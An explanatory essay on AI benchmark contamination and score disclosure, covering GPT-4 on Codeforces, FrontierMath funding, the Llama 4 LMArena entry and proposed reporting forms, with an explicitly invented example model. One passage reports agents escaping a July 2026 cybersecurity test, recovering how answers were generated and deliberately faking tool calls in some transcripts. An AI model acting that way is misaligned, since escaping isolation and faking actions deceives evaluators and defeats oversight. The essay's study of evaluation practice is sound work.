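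The researchers' standard was easy to meet because they did not judge how good each analysis was, and GPT-4 met it. OpenAI had reported strong results on programming problems from the Codeforces contest site and said there was no contamination, but outsiders then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones they tried. A difference that large is difficult to explain without some memorization, although the newer problems may also have been harder.

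A year later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed overlap between training and test data, although 12 of them published capability scores. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

The fall from nine in 30 to none in 13 exaggerates the change. The index covers only companies, which leaves out nonprofit developers with open training data. Its criteria also differ from those used in 2024. IBM, which received full marks for describing its training data and giving outsiders access to it, might have passed under the earlier criteria. However, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer all passed in 2024 and failed with newer models in 2025. Either they disclosed less or the new criteria were stricter, and the published results do not show which.

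### Missing details of the test run

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models into one database. It checked whether each result came with a few details needed to repeat the test run: the temperature and maximum output length and, for agents, also the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of results.

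Developers disclosed less than outside evaluators. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark where the database had results from both, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

Some of these gaps may exist because much of the database comes from leaderboards and automatic converters, which can lose settings that the original report gave. A missing temperature also matters less than a missing evaluation mode.

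The survey also found that independent checks are rare. For 98.2% of the combinations, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The comparison does not account for sampling error, which could explain some of these differences, since a test with 200 items has a margin of error of about 7 points.

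### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Disclosures sometimes omit who has the answers. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch AI's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose this. Epoch AI received permission before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and then made the partnership public without explaining what OpenAI could see.

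*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, by Epoch AI, later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was still finishing the holdout set at that point.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

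Epoch AI said in a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that it had a verbal agreement that the problems would not be used for training. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke it. But a promise not to train does not rule out a developer with the solutions testing many versions of a model or its prompts and keeping whichever scored best, which would also raise the score.

The holdout set provides a weak check. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the margin of error on 50 problems is about 12 points, so only a large inflation of the score would be visible.

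Epoch AI now discloses much more. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and gives the full prompt, the tools and the token limits. It also records a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A FrontierMath score is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher states the test version.

### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

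LMArena is a leaderboard where visitors write their own questions and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, so it has no answer key to leak. The dispute there in April 2025 was about which model had received the score.

Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 Maverick model gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download (Willison, 2025). Willison also quotes LMArena's response that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference."

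LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer answers in them, with more formatting and emoticons. LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

Meta had a partial defense, because LMArena's rules did not forbid customized models and the entry had "Experimental" in its name, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But customers cannot tell from such a label that the product will perform differently.

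Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. Companies with such access could publish their best result and withhold the others. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

If all 27 versions were equally good, the highest rating would still exceed the true one by about two standard errors on average, or about 20 points if the standard error were 10 points. A reader can allow for this only if the developer says how many versions it tried.

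Companies with many entries also collect more of the visitors' questions and votes, which they can train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of LMArena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test with similar questions. Angulo and colleagues would probably class this as distributional contamination.

### Why each score needs its own record of the run

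A benchmark's builders can describe how they wrote the items and when they released them, but they can't know whether a later evaluator will give a model web access, leave a solution in a folder, or put the labels in the prompt by mistake. Contamination can also differ between two runs of the same model on the same test, if only one run has web access. Only the evaluator has the settings and logs for each run, so the evaluator has to report them with the score.

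Angulo and colleagues say that the other four types can be assessed once, when the benchmark is released. That seems too optimistic for a public test, since a model trained a year later may have the test in its training data. Disclosures have to be updated for each model's training exposure and for each score's access during the run.

Several models escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026, which shows how hard it can be to certify a run. According to the outside investigation that Angulo and colleagues summarize, the agents worked out how the benchmark generated its answers. OpenAI, which ran the test, said the method could be recovered from the benchmark's published code, so the models did not have to escape to get the answers. The investigators also estimated that the agents deliberately faked tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts. An evaluator therefore needs evidence from outside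 the run, such as network monitoring, if a model may have escaped.

### What the proposed standards cover

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for reporting scores. Angulo and colleagues' form has four fields: scores for separate groups of items, the elicitation budget, contamination controls, and whether anyone can generate new items. STREAM, a 2025 standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, covers the test run in more detail. Evaluation Cards mainly use information already public.

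| Standard | Training exposure | Access during the run | Mode and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-field form | A status for each of four types | A status, based on network access, log review and monitoring | Harness, version, budget and attempts |
| STREAM | Not covered | Tool access | Prompts, sampling, harness design and resource limits |
| Evaluation Cards | One general entry on contamination | No separate entry | Temperature and output length; more for agents |

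The descriptions of STREAM and of the gap in Evaluation Cards come from Angulo and colleagues, who are promoting their own form. Their form has no separate entry for privileged information, such as the profile in AttuneBench's Omniscient mode, so an evaluator would have to remember to add the mode under elicitation.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on the US agency's draft voluntary guide to benchmark tests of language models. The guide aims to make results more valid, transparent and reproducible. The international guidance in NAAIMES (2026) refers evaluators to this draft for more on designing an agent's harness and isolating its test environment, so the draft bears most directly on what an agent can access during the run.

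The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its documentation form covers where the training data came from. This information is meant for regulators and companies that build on the model, and developers do not have to publish it. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code were slightly more transparent than the others, mostly about how people use their models. None of the signatories in the index adequately disclosed train-test overlap.

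### A disclosure for an invented AttuneBench score

Suppose an outside lab tests an invented model, Larch 2, on AttuneBench. Using the four-field form, with a few additions prompted by the FrontierMath and LMArena disputes, it could publish this record:

| Entry | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Score | 53.1 out of 100 (95% interval 52.1 to 54.1); Default mode; all 200 conversations |
| Model | Larch 2, the version sold to customers, tested online on November 12, 2026; no other versions tested |
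| Evaluator | An outside lab that received no money from the developer |
| Access to answers | The conversations and labels are public; there is no private holdout set |
| Groups of items | The three participants with the most conversations: 53.4 (128 conversations, 52.2 to 54.6). The other eight: 52.6 (72 conversations, 51.0 to 54.2). The lab chose the groups before scoring |
| Elicitation budget | AttuneBench's public harness, unmodified, version recorded; one attempt; the developer's default settings; no tools |
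| Direct contamination | **Unknown.** The developer does not say when training ended or what data it used |
| Derivative contamination | Not applicable. Participants wrote about their own lives, not from published documents |
| Temporal contamination | Not applicable. No answer depends on a later event |
| Distributional contamination | Not controlled. The lab did not try reworded or new conversations |
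| Acquired contamination | **Unknown.** The lab found no hidden labels in the roughly 4,800 requests it sent, but can't see what happens on the developer's servers |
| New items | None. The lab used the published conversations |

The intervals treat the conversations as independent. Because the same eleven people supplied all of them, the true margins are probably wider.

Angulo and colleagues recommend specifying whether each "unknown" means that outsiders couldn't check, that nobody checked, or that the developer knows but won't say. Only Larch 2's developer could settle whether direct contamination occurred, by searching the model's training data for AttuneBench conversations and publishing the number found.

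People filling in such a form can easily claim too much. Angulo and colleagues marked acquired contamination as "controlled" in their own worked example because the network was off and someone had reviewed the logs. But nobody had monitored whether the isolation held, so the correct entry is "unknown" under the rule they later adopted.

### Cost, secrecy and false statements

Filling in forms takes time, and a system card may cover dozens of tests. Reuel and colleagues extract the information automatically because, they note, developers have not widely adopted earlier documentation that had to be filled in by hand. But software can't recover a setting that nobody wrote down. Most of the entries for Larch 2 would take an evaluator only minutes, because anyone who has run a test knows the mode, the harness and the number of attempts. Reviewing logs and searching training data take much more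 work, and an evaluator who can't do them can write "unknown", though the form would be of little use if every evaluator did so.

Companies also have a reason to keep their training data secret. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Zhang and colleagues reply that a developer can publish overlap statistics without releasing the data. Saying that 3% of a test's items appeared in the training data reveals very little about the rest of that data, although it could be awkward if the test came from copyrighted books. IBM received full marks for describing its training data, which suggests that secrecy is partly a choice. A company can also name the evaluation mode without revealing anything about its training data.

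The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can lie or be wrong, and nobody outside can tell. Angulo and colleagues accept that their form cannot prevent false statements, but the form does make them specific enough to check in some cases. For example, if Meta had stated that its LMArena entry was the public version of Maverick, anyone could have tested that version and compared the results.

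Outsiders can't reliably check claims about training data, because they can't repeat the search and the detectors available to them are unreliable. An independent auditor could search the data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the overlap figures. The public would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company whose score is in question.
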